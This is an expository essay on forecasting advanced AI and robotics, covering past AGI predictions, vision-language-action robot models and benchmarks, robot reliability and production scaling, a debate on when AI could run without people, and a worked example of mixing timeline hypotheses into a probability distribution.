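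Forecasts of general intelligence have a much worse record. In 1965, the AI pioneer Herbert Simon predicted that machines would be able to do any work a man could do within 20 years. In 1970, *Life* magazine quoted Marvin Minsky, another founder of the field, as saying that a machine with the general intelligence of an average human was three to eight years away, though Minsky later said the magazine had misquoted him. In March 2024, Elon Musk wrote that AI would probably be smarter than any single human the following year, but no such AI existed by the end of 2025.

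In March 2025, Dario Amodei of Anthropic said that AI would be writing 90% of code within three to six months. Six months later, that was true of some teams at Anthropic but not of the industry. Anthropic also predicted that powerful AI, roughly a system as able as a Nobel laureate in most fields, would arrive by late 2026 or early 2027. Ryan Greenblatt put the chance of this at about 6% in Redwood Research's *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027?*, and with only weeks left, his doubt will probably prove right. But he underestimated how much AI would speed up its own development this year. He expected a speedup of only 1.15 to 1.3 times, according to thezvi in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, and METR's figures came out well above that.

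Most of the record shows that contrast. Since 2022, people have underestimated AI on tests with definite answers, while the predictions that came too early were mostly about AI that could do everything a person can. An SAR falls between the two, because much of AI research has measurable results but choosing what to research does not. A forecaster should therefore move the panel's dates of 2047 and 2050 earlier, by more for an SAR than for AI that can do every desk job. The record also supports keeping a substantial chance that TED-AI arrives years after the first SAR.

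## Can the methods behind language models teach robots to do physical work?

The forecasts above are mostly about work that can be done at a computer. A general-purpose robot is a separate milestone. Robot makers are trying to reach it with the methods that produced language models, and their robots have improved quickly. In one company's tests, robots now complete household chores a little over half the time in homes they have never seen. That is good evidence that the methods also work for physical tasks, but the robots still fail too often to do a cleaner's job.

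### From camera images to movements

A vision-language-action model (VLA) takes in camera images and a written instruction and produces commands for a robot's motors. Developers usually build one from a language model that can also process images, because such a model already links a phrase like "the fruit on the largest plate" to the right part of a picture. Ai, Amin and colleagues, in *π0.7*, describe a VLA that the start-up Physical Intelligence announced in April 2026. It works roughly as follows:

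1. Up to four cameras supply the current view and as many as six earlier frames each, taken a second apart. Sensors supply the positions of the robot's joints.
2. A language model with four billion parameters processes all of this together with an instruction, such as "pick up the peeler".
3. A smaller network, the action expert, produces the next 50 motor commands, which last one second on most of the company's robots.
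4. The robot carries out the first 15 or 25 commands, and the model plans again from new images.

During training, the network sees recordings of robots at work and learns to make the average of this quantity as large as possible:

log π(a | o, C)

Here a is the next short stretch of movement in the recording, o is what the cameras and joint sensors have just registered, C is the instruction, and π is the probability the network assigns to that movement. Language models train the same way, with the next token in place of the movement.

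A language model chooses each token from a fixed list, but a robot's joint can turn to any angle. The action expert therefore starts from random numbers and corrects them five times to produce a movement. Different random numbers can lead to different movements, so if half the demonstrations go around a cup on the left and half on the right, the action expert can learn both routes. A network that learned the average movement would drive the arm into the cup.

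### Where the training data comes from

The basic source of training data is teleoperation, in which a person controls the robot remotely. The roboticist Benjie Holson describes the usual procedure in *Benjie's Humanoid Olympic Games*. An operator moves one robot arm by hand while a second copies it, or uses a virtual-reality headset, and repeats a 10-to-30-second task hundreds of times. The operator usually can't feel what the robot is touching and struggles to control its fingers separately, so the recordings don't contain those skills.

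Simulation is much cheaper. A developer can run thousands of simulated robots at once and reward those that stay upright or match a recorded human motion. The developer can also vary friction and weight at random so that the learned behavior works on a real machine. Simulators handle rigid bodies on a hard floor well, but they are much worse at cloth, grease and peanut butter.

There is plenty of video of people doing chores, but it doesn't show how hard they grip or how a robot should move its joints. The robot maker Figure reported in *Project Go-Big* that its robots could navigate cluttered rooms after training on human video alone. Navigating a room is easier to learn from video than folding a shirt.

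Reinforcement learning can make a robot better at a task than its human teachers. Physical Intelligence used it to make earlier models faster and more reliable at specific jobs, such as making espresso and assembling boxes. The company then added the robots' own attempts, including failures, to the training data for π0.7.

Training on failures is unwise without precautions, so Ai and colleagues labeled recordings with their speed, a quality score from 1 to 5 and any mistakes. When the robot works, the prompt specifies quality 5 and no mistakes. To test the labels, they trained eight models on the best 30%, 50%, 80% or all of a set of laundry recordings, with and without labels. The models trained with labels kept improving as worse recordings were added, while more data could make the models without labels worse.

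### Why running is easier than laundry

At the World Humanoid Robot Games in Beijing in August 2026, a robot ran 100 metres in under nine seconds, faster than Usain Bolt's record of 9.58 seconds. The best time a year earlier had been over 20 seconds, according to Understanding AI (2026). But humanoids at the same games struggled to hammer nails, as Nature's *‘Robot Olympics’ reveal humanoids' rapid progress* (2026) reports.

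Running is hard to coordinate, but a runner's surroundings hardly change. Brian Machado, who runs the robotics company Bracket Bot, told Understanding AI that dancing is simpler than most tasks because "the floor doesn't do anything". Developers can therefore simulate these movements accurately and let a simulated robot fall over millions of times at almost no cost. But a pillow, a bag of crisps and a glass of water each respond differently when a robot picks them up. *Humanoid robots can sprint and box* (Fung, 2026) gives the example of a T-shirt, which changes shape whenever anyone lifts a corner and may have its sleeves hidden.

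Engineers call this mismatch Moravec's paradox, after the roboticist Hans Moravec. Physical Intelligence's *Moravec's Paradox and the Robot Olympics* (2025) attributes it partly to evolution, which made people so good at using their hands that they don't notice how hard it is. It also explains why text helps so little, since people don't write detailed instructions for moving an arm to scrub a pan when they can already do it and would struggle to put it into words.

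### The Humanoid Olympics

Holson thought the Beijing games tested the wrong things. In September 2025, he published 15 tasks that most people find easy, such as turning a sock inside out, making a peanut butter sandwich and using a key. A robot had to do each task by itself, in an uncut video, and could take at most ten times as long as Holson had.

Physical Intelligence did ten of the tasks within three and a half months. It also peeled an orange, but with a metal tool, which broke the rules. Scientific American's *He built the ultimate test for humanoid robots, and they beat it* counts 11, probably because it includes the orange. Operators first demonstrated each task many times. For the sock task, the model trained on 176 successful examples, or about eight hours of data.

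The robots succeeded in 52% of attempts on average, and Understanding AI reports that they took four to ten times as long as a person on almost all the tasks. The company said it had not tried to maximize the success rate. It also gave the same demonstrations to an ordinary vision-language model with no earlier training on robots. That model never completed a task and got 9% of the way through on average, compared with 72% for the company's own model. So the few hours of demonstrations were enough only because the company's model had already learned from many other tasks.

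Holson had chosen several tasks because he thought they needed a sense of force or hands with many fingers. Robots and Startups' *Pi wins humanoid olympics then Figure drops new Helix 02 brain* quotes him admitting that he was wrong, since the robots managed with cameras and simple pincers. This is another failed prediction about a method's limits, and it came from someone who knows the field well and wanted robots to succeed.

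In January 2026, Holson set 15 harder tasks in *Benjie's Humanoid Olympics*. They include catching a thrown egg, hammering a nail flush with the wood, putting on a duvet cover and taking the rubbish out to the kerb. By early September, Understanding AI could find no announced solution to any of them.

Some other results come close. Figure's robots have since made beds in unfamiliar homes, though Holson's version requires two sheets, a comforter and decorative pillows. Global Times' *Robots make beds, shelve books as China's robot games leave stadium* (2026) describes a contest in a Beijing hotel where robots had 30 minutes to deliver luggage, restock a room and make the bed. Remotely controlled runs counted for half. GMT8 Press' *The Star Moving Era won the first place in the Benjie's Olympics* (2026) reports that a Chinese company's robot peeled an orange without a tool, a task from the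 first list.

The January list therefore appears mostly or entirely unsolved. This is only weak evidence of a limit, because nobody knows how many companies have tried.

### The case that more data will be enough

The strongest evidence for scaling is that robots have begun to do things nobody taught them directly. Ai and colleagues had many recordings of small robots folding laundry, but none of a pair of large industrial arms doing it. Controlled by the model π0.7, the large arms folded shirts with an 80% success rate. Ten of the team's most experienced operators, who averaged 375 hours of practice, succeeded 80.6% of the time when they first used the large arms to fold shirts by remote control. The operators of the small robots had often tilted the gripper, but the model gripped the cloth from straight above, which suited the large arms.

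New tasks are harder. Physical Intelligence's *π0.7* (2026) reports that when the model was asked to load a sweet potato into an air fryer, it did part of the job after some false starts but did not finish. It did much better when a person talked it through the steps. The researchers then trained a second model to give those instructions, and the robot could do the job without a person's help. If this works widely, people could teach robots new chores by talking to them, which would take much less work than collecting hundreds of demonstrations.

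π0.7 often succeeds more than 90% of the time on tasks from its training data, and 60–80% of the time on new ones. Ai and colleagues caution that they can't always tell which tasks are new. After a long search, for example, they found two recordings of a robot closing an air fryer. They also checked whether variety in the data helps. Removing the most varied 20% of the recordings made the model much worse at new tasks than removing a random 20%.

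Figure published results for its Helix 2.5 model in September. The company sent robots to 30 unfamiliar homes to tidy living rooms, make beds and fold towels, and counted a trial as a success only if the robot finished the whole task. The robots succeeded in 56% of trials. An otherwise identical model that had not trained on Index, the company's collection of human video, succeeded in 8% according to *A new AI model for general-purpose humanoid robots* (Fox, 2026), or 9% according to *Physical AI takes robots into factory pilots and home trials* (Market Business News). The robots had practised these three chores elsewhere, so the trials did not test whether they could do new ones.

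Fox also reports that performance rose steadily as Figure added more video, which suggests a scaling law like those for language models. The forecast depends on how quickly failures fall as data grows. If every tenfold increase in data halves the failure rate, Figure would need about 600 million times as much data to get from 44% failures to 0.1%. If a tenfold increase instead cuts failures by a factor of ten, it would need 440 times as much.

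Google DeepMind (2026) announced Gemini Robotics 2 in July. The company says the model can make a humanoid walk, crouch and handle objects to tidy a cluttered room, and can adapt to a new robot body in a few hours. Humanoid.guide's *Google DeepMind demonstrates Gemini Robotics 2 humanoid control* notes that the success rates come from the company and have not been independently tested. Figure's and Physical Intelligence's numbers are also self-reported and untested by outsiders, but both companies reported enough failures to make their numbers more believable than a video of one success.

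General AI models can also direct a robot without controlling its joints. *Introducing Gemini Robotics ER 2* describes a Google reasoning model that supervises a vision-language-action model (VLA) and stops the robot when someone comes near. Theophile Gervet, president of the start-up Genesis AI, expects general AI companies to solve long-term planning, which would leave robot makers to teach tasks that take five to ten minutes. Understanding AI questions whether planning can be separated from physical tasks this way, because people often change their plans after discovering something with their hands. The past year's improvements in language models should help robots plan tasks such as making dinner, but they won't help much with physical steps such as opening a jar.

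### The case that robots need something else

Ken Goldberg, a roboticist at the University of California, Berkeley, argued in *Science Robotics* in 2025 that robots face a data gap of 100,000 years. That is about how long a person would need to read the text that trained a large language model. The web contains almost no recordings of motor commands, so robots have nothing comparable to learn from. Goldberg proposes using conventional engineering to make robots useful sooner, so that they can collect data while they work.

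The gap in hours is closing faster than that number suggests. Figure's *Introducing Index* reports that people upload 4.9 years of video to the company every day. At that rate, collecting 100,000 years of video would take 56 years. If uploads grew a hundredfold, as Figure plans, it would take about seven months. But a robot learns less from an hour of video of someone washing dishes than from an hour of someone operating the robot, and nobody has published a reliable estimate of how much less.

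Rodney Brooks, who co-founded the company that made the Roomba vacuum cleaner, agrees with humanoid makers that their machines make sense only if they can handle objects as people do. He doubts that video can teach this, because video doesn't record touch. A human hand has about 17,000 touch sensors. People with numbed fingertips take several times as long to pick up and light a match, even though they can see it.

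The Humanoid Olympics count against the strongest version of this argument, since robots without a sense of touch spread peanut butter and turned keys. But they were slow and failed about half the time, as a person with numb fingers might. Figure also seems to think touch matters. Its newest robot has fingertip sensors that can detect a force of three grams, and in *Introducing Helix 02* the company credits these sensors and the robot's palm cameras with letting it pick out single pills and measure doses with a syringe.

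LeCun's objection that machines need a model of the physical world applies more directly to robots than to chatbots. π0.7 already uses a version of this idea. A separate network generates an image of how the scene should look a few seconds later, and the VLA produces movements to match it. These images improved its shirt folding. LeCun would rather have models predict abstract features than whole images, but this result suggests that developers can add a world model to the present approach without replacing it.

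Commercial robots that use this approach are still limited. In May 2026, a writer for Understanding AI watched a robot from the Chinese company Galbot take boxes off shelves in a pharmacy warehouse. It needed about 40 seconds for each item, though Galbot said newer installations were twice as fast. Whenever the warehouse added a product, Galbot had to train the robot to pick it up.

### Doing it once and doing it all day

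A demonstration shows that a robot can do a task, but an employer also needs to know how often it will fail. The table assumes the robot does the task 200 times a day. The last column gives how many successes in a row would show, with 95% confidence, that the true success rate is at least as high as stated.

| Success rate | Failures | Successes in a row needed as proof |
|---|---|---|
| 52% | 96 a day | 5 |
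| 90% | 20 a day | 29 |
| 99% | 2 a day | 299 |
| 99.9% | 1 every 5 days | About 3,000 |
| 99.99% | 1 every 50 days | About 30,000 |

A company could film five successes in an afternoon, but 30,000 would take 150 days at 200 a day. A software change would also put the earlier results in doubt.

Robots can tolerate more failures if they notice them. Jonathan Roberts, in *Beyond Spectacle*, considers the hardest part of the job to be recognising that something has gone wrong and working out what to do next. If a robot succeeds in 80% of attempts, notices 90% of its failures and can always try again, its final failure rate falls from 20% to 2.4%. Trying again only helps when the failure can be undone, as when a robot drops a towel rather than an egg.

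Self-driving cars are the best-documented case of the gap between a demonstration and a service. In 1995, a car built at Carnegie Mellon University steered itself for 98% of a trip of about 2,800 miles across the United States, while researchers worked the pedals. Waymo first opened a driverless service to the general public in 2020, in part of Phoenix. It then expanded one area at a time. In early 2026, Robots and Startups still listed rides to San Francisco's airport as news. Developers spent most of the 25 years between the 1995 trip and the Phoenix service on situations that almost never happen on any given trip.

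Proving that the cars were safe also took a long time. About 1.09 people die for every 100 million miles Americans drive. In 2016, Nidhi Kalra and Susan Paddock of the research organisation RAND calculated that a fleet would have to drive 275 million miles without a death to show, with 95% confidence, that it was at least as safe as human drivers. Waymo did not pass 100 million driverless miles until 2025.

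Household robots may not need as long as self-driving cars. Mistakes like a badly folded towel are harmless, and a slow robot can stop and ask for help. 1X, which is taking orders for a home robot called NEO, lets owners schedule supervision by a remote expert for unfamiliar tasks. In other ways, homes are harder for robots than roads are for cars. Roads have lanes, signs and rules, while every kitchen is different. A car can usually pull over, but a humanoid that cuts its power on the stairs will fall and could injure someone below.

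Machines also wear out. During a ten-month pilot at a BMW factory, Figure's previous robot moved over 90,000 metal parts in about 1,250 hours, behind extra safety barriers. NTV's *İnsansı robot dokuz günde 560 kilometre yürüdü* (2026) reports that the company used what it learned there to redesign the wrist, removing circuit boards and cables that moved. In May 2026, its current robots took turns sorting packages for about 200 hours and sorted 249,560, or about one every three seconds. This is good evidence that the robots can keep up a single repetitive task, but little evidence of how well they would last in a family home.

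### Software, hardware and what nobody knows

Remote control can help distinguish a robot's software limits from its hardware limits. If an operator can make the robot do a job, its hardware is good enough and it lacks only the software. Tesla's Optimus robots served drinks at a party in 2024, almost certainly under remote control, so their hardware could already do some of a bartender's work. An operator's failure doesn't prove that the hardware is inadequate, because someone who can't feel what the robot is touching may fail at a job that the same robot could do with better software.

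By this test, the main limits on simple household work are in software. Robots adapt poorly to new objects and tasks, recover badly from mistakes and lose track of long jobs. Physical Intelligence's recent models can remember up to about 15 minutes of work by summarising it in text, but assembling kitchen cabinets takes hours. None of these limits looks fundamental, since π0.7 and Helix 2.5 both made progress in handling new situations in the past year.

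Hardware also limits what robots can do. Physical Intelligence could not attempt Holson's dress-shirt task because its gripper was too wide to fit inside a sleeve. Figure's current robot runs for five hours on a charge. Engineers know how to make a narrower gripper or swap a battery, but a hand with human strength, touch and durability is much harder to build. The shirt-folding comparison suggests that hardware may soon matter more, because the software already does about as well as experts using the same arms for the first time. Some of the remaining failures may therefore come from the arms.

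Nobody knows whether robots need a human-like sense of touch to work at human speed, or how much data it would take to get from 56% to 99.9% success in unfamiliar homes. Either could delay such robots by a few years or a few decades. The most useful evidence would be failure rates over thousands of attempts, in homes the company did not choose, for several generations of the same robot.

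## How fast could capable robots spread, and would superintelligence speed them up?

A forecast of when robots will arrive could refer to any of three successive dates. The first is when some robot can do most manual tasks in unfamiliar places. The second is when a company sells one that does them cheaply and reliably enough to replace a paid worker. The third is when tens of millions of these robots are at work. The gaps between them could be long, because a laboratory could reach the first with a single machine that costs a million dollars and breaks down every few days.

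### Output and prices today

*How Fast Could Robot Production Scale Up?* (Denain and Rivière, 2026), a study for Epoch AI, estimates that manufacturers made about 16,000 humanoids in 2025 and that output was doubling every six months. The research firm Counterpoint counted more than 22,000 shipments in the first half of 2026 and expects over 50,000 for the year (The Standard, *Global humanoid robot shipments surge 300pc in H1, led by Agibot*, 2026). Morgan Stanley began the year expecting China to ship 14,000 in 2026, then raised its forecast to 28,000 and later to 50,000 (NDTV, *China's Humanoid Robot Market Could Reach $15 Billion By 2030*, 2026). The bank now expects up to 446,000 a year by 2030.

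Prices are falling too. Hindustan Times' *Humanoid robots are coming* reports that the average humanoid from the Chinese company Unitree cost about $23,000 in 2025, 72% less than in 2023. Some of that drop may come from selling smaller models.

These figures are a poor guide to demand for robots that do useful work, since over 60% of the humanoids shipped in the first half of 2026 went to entertainment, data collection or research. Denain and Rivière consider the current growth rate anomalous for this reason. Extending it would give about 75 million humanoids in 2031, a figure they treat as highly speculative. Forecasters also have to specify which robots they are counting, because factories already make some 33 million wheeled robots a year, mostly vacuum cleaners.

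### How quickly could factories respond?

Denain and Rivière ask what would happen if robots suddenly became able to do most manual work and almost everyone wanted one. They first look at how much past emergencies sped up production.

| Case | Yearly growth before | Yearly growth after |
|---|---|---|
| American fighter planes, Second World War | 1.25 times | 2.8 times |
| American tanks, Second World War | 2.57 times | 4.47 times |
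| American synthetic rubber, Second World War | None | 4.65 times |
| Small piloted drones, war in Ukraine | 1.11 times | 1.32 times |
| American and European artillery shells, war in Ukraine | None | 1.7 times |

Suppose the surge in demand comes at the end of 2027, when the world is making about 200,000 humanoids a year. If output then grew as fast as it did in the closest historical cases, it would reach 10–30 million a year by the end of 2030.

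An estimate based on factories and parts is somewhat lower. A new factory takes six to nine months to build in China if money isn't a constraint, and two years or more in most Western countries, though an American car plant can be converted in six to ten months. Making 10 million humanoids a year would require about 20 factories the size of Tesla's in Texas. Building those factories would take about 40,000 people, and running them would take 40,000 to 120,000.

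Most parts are plentiful, but reducers are scarcer. A reducer is a precision gearbox that lets a small, fast motor lift a heavy limb. A fairly basic humanoid needs six planetary reducers, and the world makes about three million a year, enough for 500,000 humanoids if nobody else bought any. More dexterous hands could triple the number of reducers in each robot. But reducers are much easier to make than computer chips, and Denain and Rivière think a surge in demand could increase output 10- to 30-fold.

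They conclude that 1.5–3 million humanoids a year is clearly achievable by the end of 2030 and 5–10 million is plausible, while more than 15 million would require unusual luck. If output then stopped growing, making 20 million robots would take two years at 10 million a year and over 13 years at 1.5 million. So even if useful robots appeared at the end of 2027, tens of millions would be unlikely before about 2032.

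### What happened after driverless cars worked

Working machines don't always spread quickly, as Waymo shows. Six years after opening its Phoenix service to the public (Waymo, 2020), the company had about 4,000 cars in 15 American cities (Ramirez, *Waymo plans to quintuple fleet to 20,000, Semafor reports*). It reportedly wants 8,000 cars by the end of 2026 and 20,000 a year after that.

Waymo's growth has been fast in percentage terms, but it has been uneven and started from almost nothing. Waymo gave 15 million rides in 2025, three times as many as the year before, according to Infobae's *Alphabet apuesta por los robotaxis de Waymo* (2026). In October 2025, its co-chief executive set a target of a million rides a week by the end of 2026, according to Observer's *Waymo Co-CEO Tekedra Mawakana on What’s Next* (2025). That would mean about 36 rides per car every day with 4,000 cars, or 18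 with 8,000.

In California, Waymo gave about 357,000 rides a week in September 2026, 50% more than a year earlier, but it gave 3% fewer rides in the third quarter than in the second. *Waymo's California Rides Hit A Record, But Empty Miles Are Piling Up* (Hubbard, 2026) links the weak summer to a pause of more than two months in freeway driving. The cars drove nearly half of their miles without a passenger. Remote staff stepped in about five times per 1,000 miles, and that rate did not fall between the two quarters, so Waymo needs more support staff as its cars drive more. Alphabet's division for experimental businesses, which includes Waymo, lost $2.05 billion in the third quarter on $372 million of revenue.

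Household robots could avoid some of these delays because their makers can sell them instead of running a fleet, and don't need a regulator's approval for each new city. Infobae's *Los robots tendrán un impacto económico asombroso* (2026) predicts that homes will come first, partly because few people will object to a machine that loads the dishwasher. Even so, it reports that experts expect it to take 5 to 15 years for the first million humanoids to reach American homes. Repairs and remote help would probably slow robot makers as much as they have slowed Waymo.

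### When could AI do without people?

In January 2026, Ajeya Cotra of METR proposed a much more demanding milestone called self-sufficient AI. To meet it, AI systems would have to be able to keep their power stations running, repair their machines, mine materials, make new chips and continue to multiply if every human died. Cotra thinks this is more likely than not within ten years and might happen within five. The journalist Timothy B. Lee gives it less than a 10% chance within 20 years in *How Long Until AI Doesn’t Need Humans?*, his 2026 debate with Cotra in the magazine *Asterisk*. His median is 50 years, and he sees a 10–20% chance that it never happens. Lee could still expect useful household robots much sooner, because self-sufficiency requires machines to do every essential job.

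Cotra and Lee disagree first about whether today's humanoids are limited by their software or their hardware. Cotra leans towards software, which would mean that better AI could make existing machines useful. Lee thinks the hardware is also far from good enough, especially the hands. According to Hindustan Times, the best robot hands now match human hands in dexterity but not in sensitivity, since a person can find a single grain of sand by touch. The robot arms that matched expert operators at folding shirts support Cotra's view for simple housework, but they are much weaker evidence about harder jobs such as repairing a power station.

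Lee's stronger argument is about repair. A human body can work for decades, but a robot whose elbow motor wears out after a week isn't worth buying. The number of robots in service is roughly the number built each year times the years each one lasts. Ten million robots a year would keep 50 million at work if each lasted five years, but fewer than 200,000 if each lasted a week. Lee also recalls watching Starship's delivery robots six years earlier and writing that they seemed about to be everywhere. The company has grown a lot, but its robots still aren't everywhere. He suspects that reliability, maintenance and thin profits held them back.

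He also expects companies to keep buying specialised machines that do 95–99% of a job, with a person doing the rest. The remaining work is spread over mines, telephone poles and crawl spaces all over the world. Cotra can imagine an AI civilisation that needs only thousands of people alongside millions of robots, but Lee thinks it would need millions of people or more.

Lee and Cotra also disagree about tacit knowledge, the know-how that nobody has written down. Lee thinks that if everyone in the semiconductor industry vanished, the rest of humanity might need decades to restart production, even with the machines and textbooks left behind. Cotra replies that companies will have trained AI on this work because automating it is profitable, and that a sufficiently general AI could work out the rest by trial and error. Her second point depends on AI learning from experience much better than it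 does today.

Cotra thinks AI might not need robots, because a superintelligence could direct laboratory research that leads to tiny, partly biological machines that copy themselves. Lee doesn't rule this out but thinks these machines could take decades to develop. The timing depends on how fast minds far beyond ours could invent new technology, which we can't infer from data on factories.

Cotra and Lee both named observations that would change their minds. Cotra would move her dates later if general-purpose robotics stagnated over the next few years, or if automation did not take over more of chip and power production. She wants someone to count the people today's AI systems depend on, which she guesses is tens of millions, and track whether the number falls. Lee would move his dates earlier if humanoids became numerous, cheap and easy to repair faster than he expects, even if their hands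 still worked poorly. If robotics advanced quickly but few of the robots were humanoids, he would take it as a sign that people remained essential.

By these tests, the evidence from 2026 somewhat favors Cotra's view. Robots improved at unfamiliar tasks, and humanoid shipments roughly quadrupled in a year. But most of those humanoids aren't doing ordinary jobs, and there is little public evidence on how long they last or what they cost to repair.

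### Forecasting superintelligence and robots together

Lee has said he wouldn't be surprised if AI had the cognitive abilities for self-sufficiency within ten years. Much of his disagreement with Cotra is therefore about what would happen after that. A forecaster can express this kind of disagreement by giving two probabilities for robots, one for a world with superintelligence and one for a world without it.

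In an invented forecast, superintelligence has a 40% chance of arriving by 2031. If it does, capable robots have a 60% chance of following by 2036, and if it doesn't, they have a 15% chance. The overall chance of capable robots by 2036 is then 0.4 × 0.6 + 0.6 × 0.15, or 33%. The table compares this forecast with one that uses the same 40% and 33% but treats the two events as independent.

| Outcome | Linked | Treated as independent |
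|---|---|---|
| Superintelligence by 2031 and capable robots by 2036 | 24% | 13% |
| Superintelligence only | 16% | 27% |
| Capable robots only | 9% | 20% |
| Neither | 51% | 40% |

Treating the two events as independent almost halves the estimated chance that both happen, which is the outcome that would change the physical economy most. It also understates the chance that neither happens. Someone who forecasts the events separately could get both probabilities right and still badly misjudge which futures to prepare for.

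Because of this link, news about language models should also change a robot forecast. If a mathematical breakthrough raised the chance of superintelligence by 2031 from 40% to 60%, the chance of capable robots by 2036 would rise from 33% to 42%, even if no robot had improved. The two would be linked even if superintelligence did nothing for robots, because both depend on similar training methods, the same chips and many of the same investors.

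### How much would superintelligence shorten the wait?

The gap between 60% and 15% rests on the assumption that superintelligence would help a great deal. The best reason to think so is that software is the main limit on robots doing simple household work. A comment on *The AI Industrial Explosion Part 5* points out that an accurate and efficient simulator could supply abundant training data for existing robots, and that building one mainly takes programming and physics. AI is already strong in both. According to Hindustan Times, OpenAI's Astra, which was not designed to control robots, taught itself to paint the Golden Gate Bridge with a robotic arm.

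Superintelligence could also speed up robot production before robots were good enough to replace people. Lee accepts that AI could in theory run a whole society by directing workers through cameras and earpieces, a decade or more before robots could replace those workers. A company could use the same method to staff new robot factories with people who had never worked in one. Once robots were capable enough, they could help build more robots. Denain and Rivière left both superintelligent management and robots building robots out of their estimates, though they expect robots building robots to speed up production after the first few waves.

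AI Frontiers' *AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion* uses records of what each industry buys from the others to estimate that physical output in a fully automated economy would double about once a year. That would be extraordinarily fast for a whole economy, but at that rate humanoid production would still take more than seven years to grow from 50,000 to 10 million a year. A single industry can grow faster by taking workers and materials from others, as tank makers did in the Second World War.

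Inference Magazine's *And then we get the robots* objects that most predictions of rapid robotics after powerful AI never specify which problems the AI would have to solve. Epoch AI's *The missing half of AI futurism debates* finds that almost nobody is studying the physical bottlenecks in detail. More machines would ease some of these bottlenecks. For example, a reliability test that would take one robot 150 days would take 150 robots one day. Tests of wear are harder to speed up. The robot maker Reflex wants its wires to survive at least 20 million bends. At one bend a second, day and night, that test takes 231 days. A superintelligence might predict from physics which designs would fail and so need fewer tests, but buyers would still want proof that the robot lasts.

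Construction has similar delays. Concrete has to set, and workers have to install and adjust machine tools before a factory can make its first gearbox. Better planning could overlap these steps, but the fastest Chinese builds, which take six to nine months, already overlap them a great deal. Superintelligence should therefore bring forward the first capable robot by more than it shortens the years of testing and building that follow. A forecaster might reasonably expect that robot within a year or two of superintelligence, and tens of millions of them three to ten years after that. There is also a small chance of a much faster spread if AI finds a way to multiply machines without ordinary factories.

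## How can a forecaster turn this uncertainty into a probability distribution?

The evidence on limits, trends and past forecasts is consistent with several futures. To assign probabilities to them, a forecaster can define a milestone, check how long comparable efforts have taken, weight the main hypotheses about the obstacles, and change the weights as new evidence comes in. The following example uses invented numbers, which readers can replace with their own.

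### Choosing a milestone

In this example, the forecaster predicts when TED-AI, an AI that beats top experts at virtually all cognitive tasks, will arrive. "Virtually all" is too vague to judge, so the forecaster writes down a rule. A panel draws 40 fields at random from a fixed list of occupations, from tax law to chip design. In each field, the AI and a leading human expert do the same tasks, some lasting months, and other experts judge the results without knowing who produced them. TED-AI has arrived when one system wins in at least 38 of the 40 fields.

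People could still disagree about who counts as a leading expert, but that would move the date by a year or two, and they would agree that the milestone is meaningful. The threshold matters more, and requiring all 40 fields would make the forecast date much later.

This forecast measures time from the end of 2026. It should give later dates than the AI Futures Project's forecasts because, unlike them, it allows for a deliberate slowdown.

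### Starting from base rates

Suppose a forecaster knows only that people have tried to build such an AI for N years and failed. Laplace's rule of succession treats each year as a trial with the same unknown chance of success. It assumes that, before the first trial, every chance from 0% to 100% is equally likely. After N failures, the chance of success in the next year is 1/(N + 2).

AI research is usually dated to a workshop at Dartmouth College in 1956. That makes 71 years of failure from 1956 through 2026, so the rule gives a 1/73, or 1.4%, chance of success in 2027. After N failures, the chance of success within the next m years is m/(N + 1 + m), which gives 12% by the end of 2036.

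Davidson (2021), in *Semi-informative priors over AI timelines*, made the same calculation as of 2020 and explained why nobody should trust it. The rule would have given the researchers at Dartmouth a 50% chance of success in their first year and a 91% chance within ten. Counting months as trials instead of years would have raised the ten-year figure to 99%.

He fixes this by choosing a more sensible chance of success in the first year. If that chance is 1/F, then after N years of failure the chance of success in the next year is 1/(F + N), and the chance of success within the next m years is m/(F + N − 1 + m).

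| Chance of success in the first year | Chance in 2027 | Chance by the end of 2036 |
|---|---|---|
| 1/2 (Laplace's rule) | 1.4% | 12% |
| 1/100 | 0.6% | 5.6% |
| 1/300 | 0.3% | 2.6% |
| 1/1,000 | 0.1% | 0.9% |

Davidson preferred 1/300 and thought anything from 1/1,000 to 1/100 reasonable. He looked at several groups of comparable projects, including 11 major advances in science and technology that took a median of 75 years, but considered all these comparisons weak. He also tried counting trials by growth in the number of researchers or computing power. Both were growing quickly, so each year contained more trials, which raised the probabilities. His overall estimate in 2021 was an 8% chance by 2036, with a plausible range of 1% to 18%.

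The forecaster must also choose how fast failures should lower the estimate. Epoch AI's *Grokking “Semi-informative priors over AI timelines”* (2022) explains this through "virtual successes", imaginary observations that represent prior confidence. If the initial chance is 1/100, 100 failures reduce it to 1/200 with one virtual success, but only to 1/110 with ten.

Giving the project of building general intelligence a 1/300 chance of success in its first year is equivalent to giving it an even chance of taking more than about 300 years. People can argue about that without agreeing on what happened in 1956, so a reader commenting on the LessWrong copy of *Grokking “Semi-informative priors over AI timelines”* went too far in calling the whole method useless because nobody can say what the "first trial" was.

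A bigger weakness is that the method uses almost no evidence about AI. Davidson calculated that if general intelligence had not arrived by 2025, his estimate for 2036 would fall from 8% to 4.6%. A forecaster who relied on the method alone would therefore have lowered their estimate just before AI began proving famous theorems. Davidson said that his framework leaves out how close the technology is and how fast it is approaching. He compared this to predicting the release date of a new iPhone, where a base rate is no use once the company has announced the date.

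Nobody has announced a date for TED-AI, but there is now far too much direct evidence to set the near-term odds from a base rate. The base rate is still useful as a reminder that ambitious research often takes most of a century, and as a fallback if the direct evidence turns out to be misleading.

### Mixing the hypotheses

The forecaster next divides the possibilities by what could hold back progress. The example uses three hypotheses: current methods are enough; the field needs new ideas; or there is a deep obstacle or a long halt, such as a lasting political ban or a financial collapse.

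Each hypothesis needs its own distribution of waiting times. A lognormal distribution, with median m and spread σ, is convenient because it never gives a negative wait and because a wait of at least twice the median is as likely as a wait of at most half the median. With σ = 0.7, there is about a two-thirds chance that the wait falls between half and double the median. The chance of arrival within t years is Φ(ln(t/m)/σ), where Φ is the standard bell curve's cumulative probability, available in any spreadsheet.

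| Hypothesis | Weight | Median wait | 80% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Current methods are enough | 50% | 3 years | 1.2 to 7.4 years |
| New ideas are needed | 35% | 10 years | 4.1 to 25 years |
| Deep obstacle or long halt | 15% | 40 years | 16 to 98 years |
| Mixture | 100% | 6 years | 1.7 to 35 years |

A forecaster can find the mixture's chance of arrival by a given date by multiplying each hypothesis's chance by its weight and adding the results. The three chances of arrival within four years are 66%, 10% and almost zero, so the total is 0.5 × 66% + 0.35 × 10%, or about 36%.

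A forecaster should average the probabilities, not the dates. The weighted average of the three medians is 11 years, but the mixture gives a 68% chance that TED-AI arrives sooner than that. The average wait is longer, about 14 years, because a few very long waits raise it.

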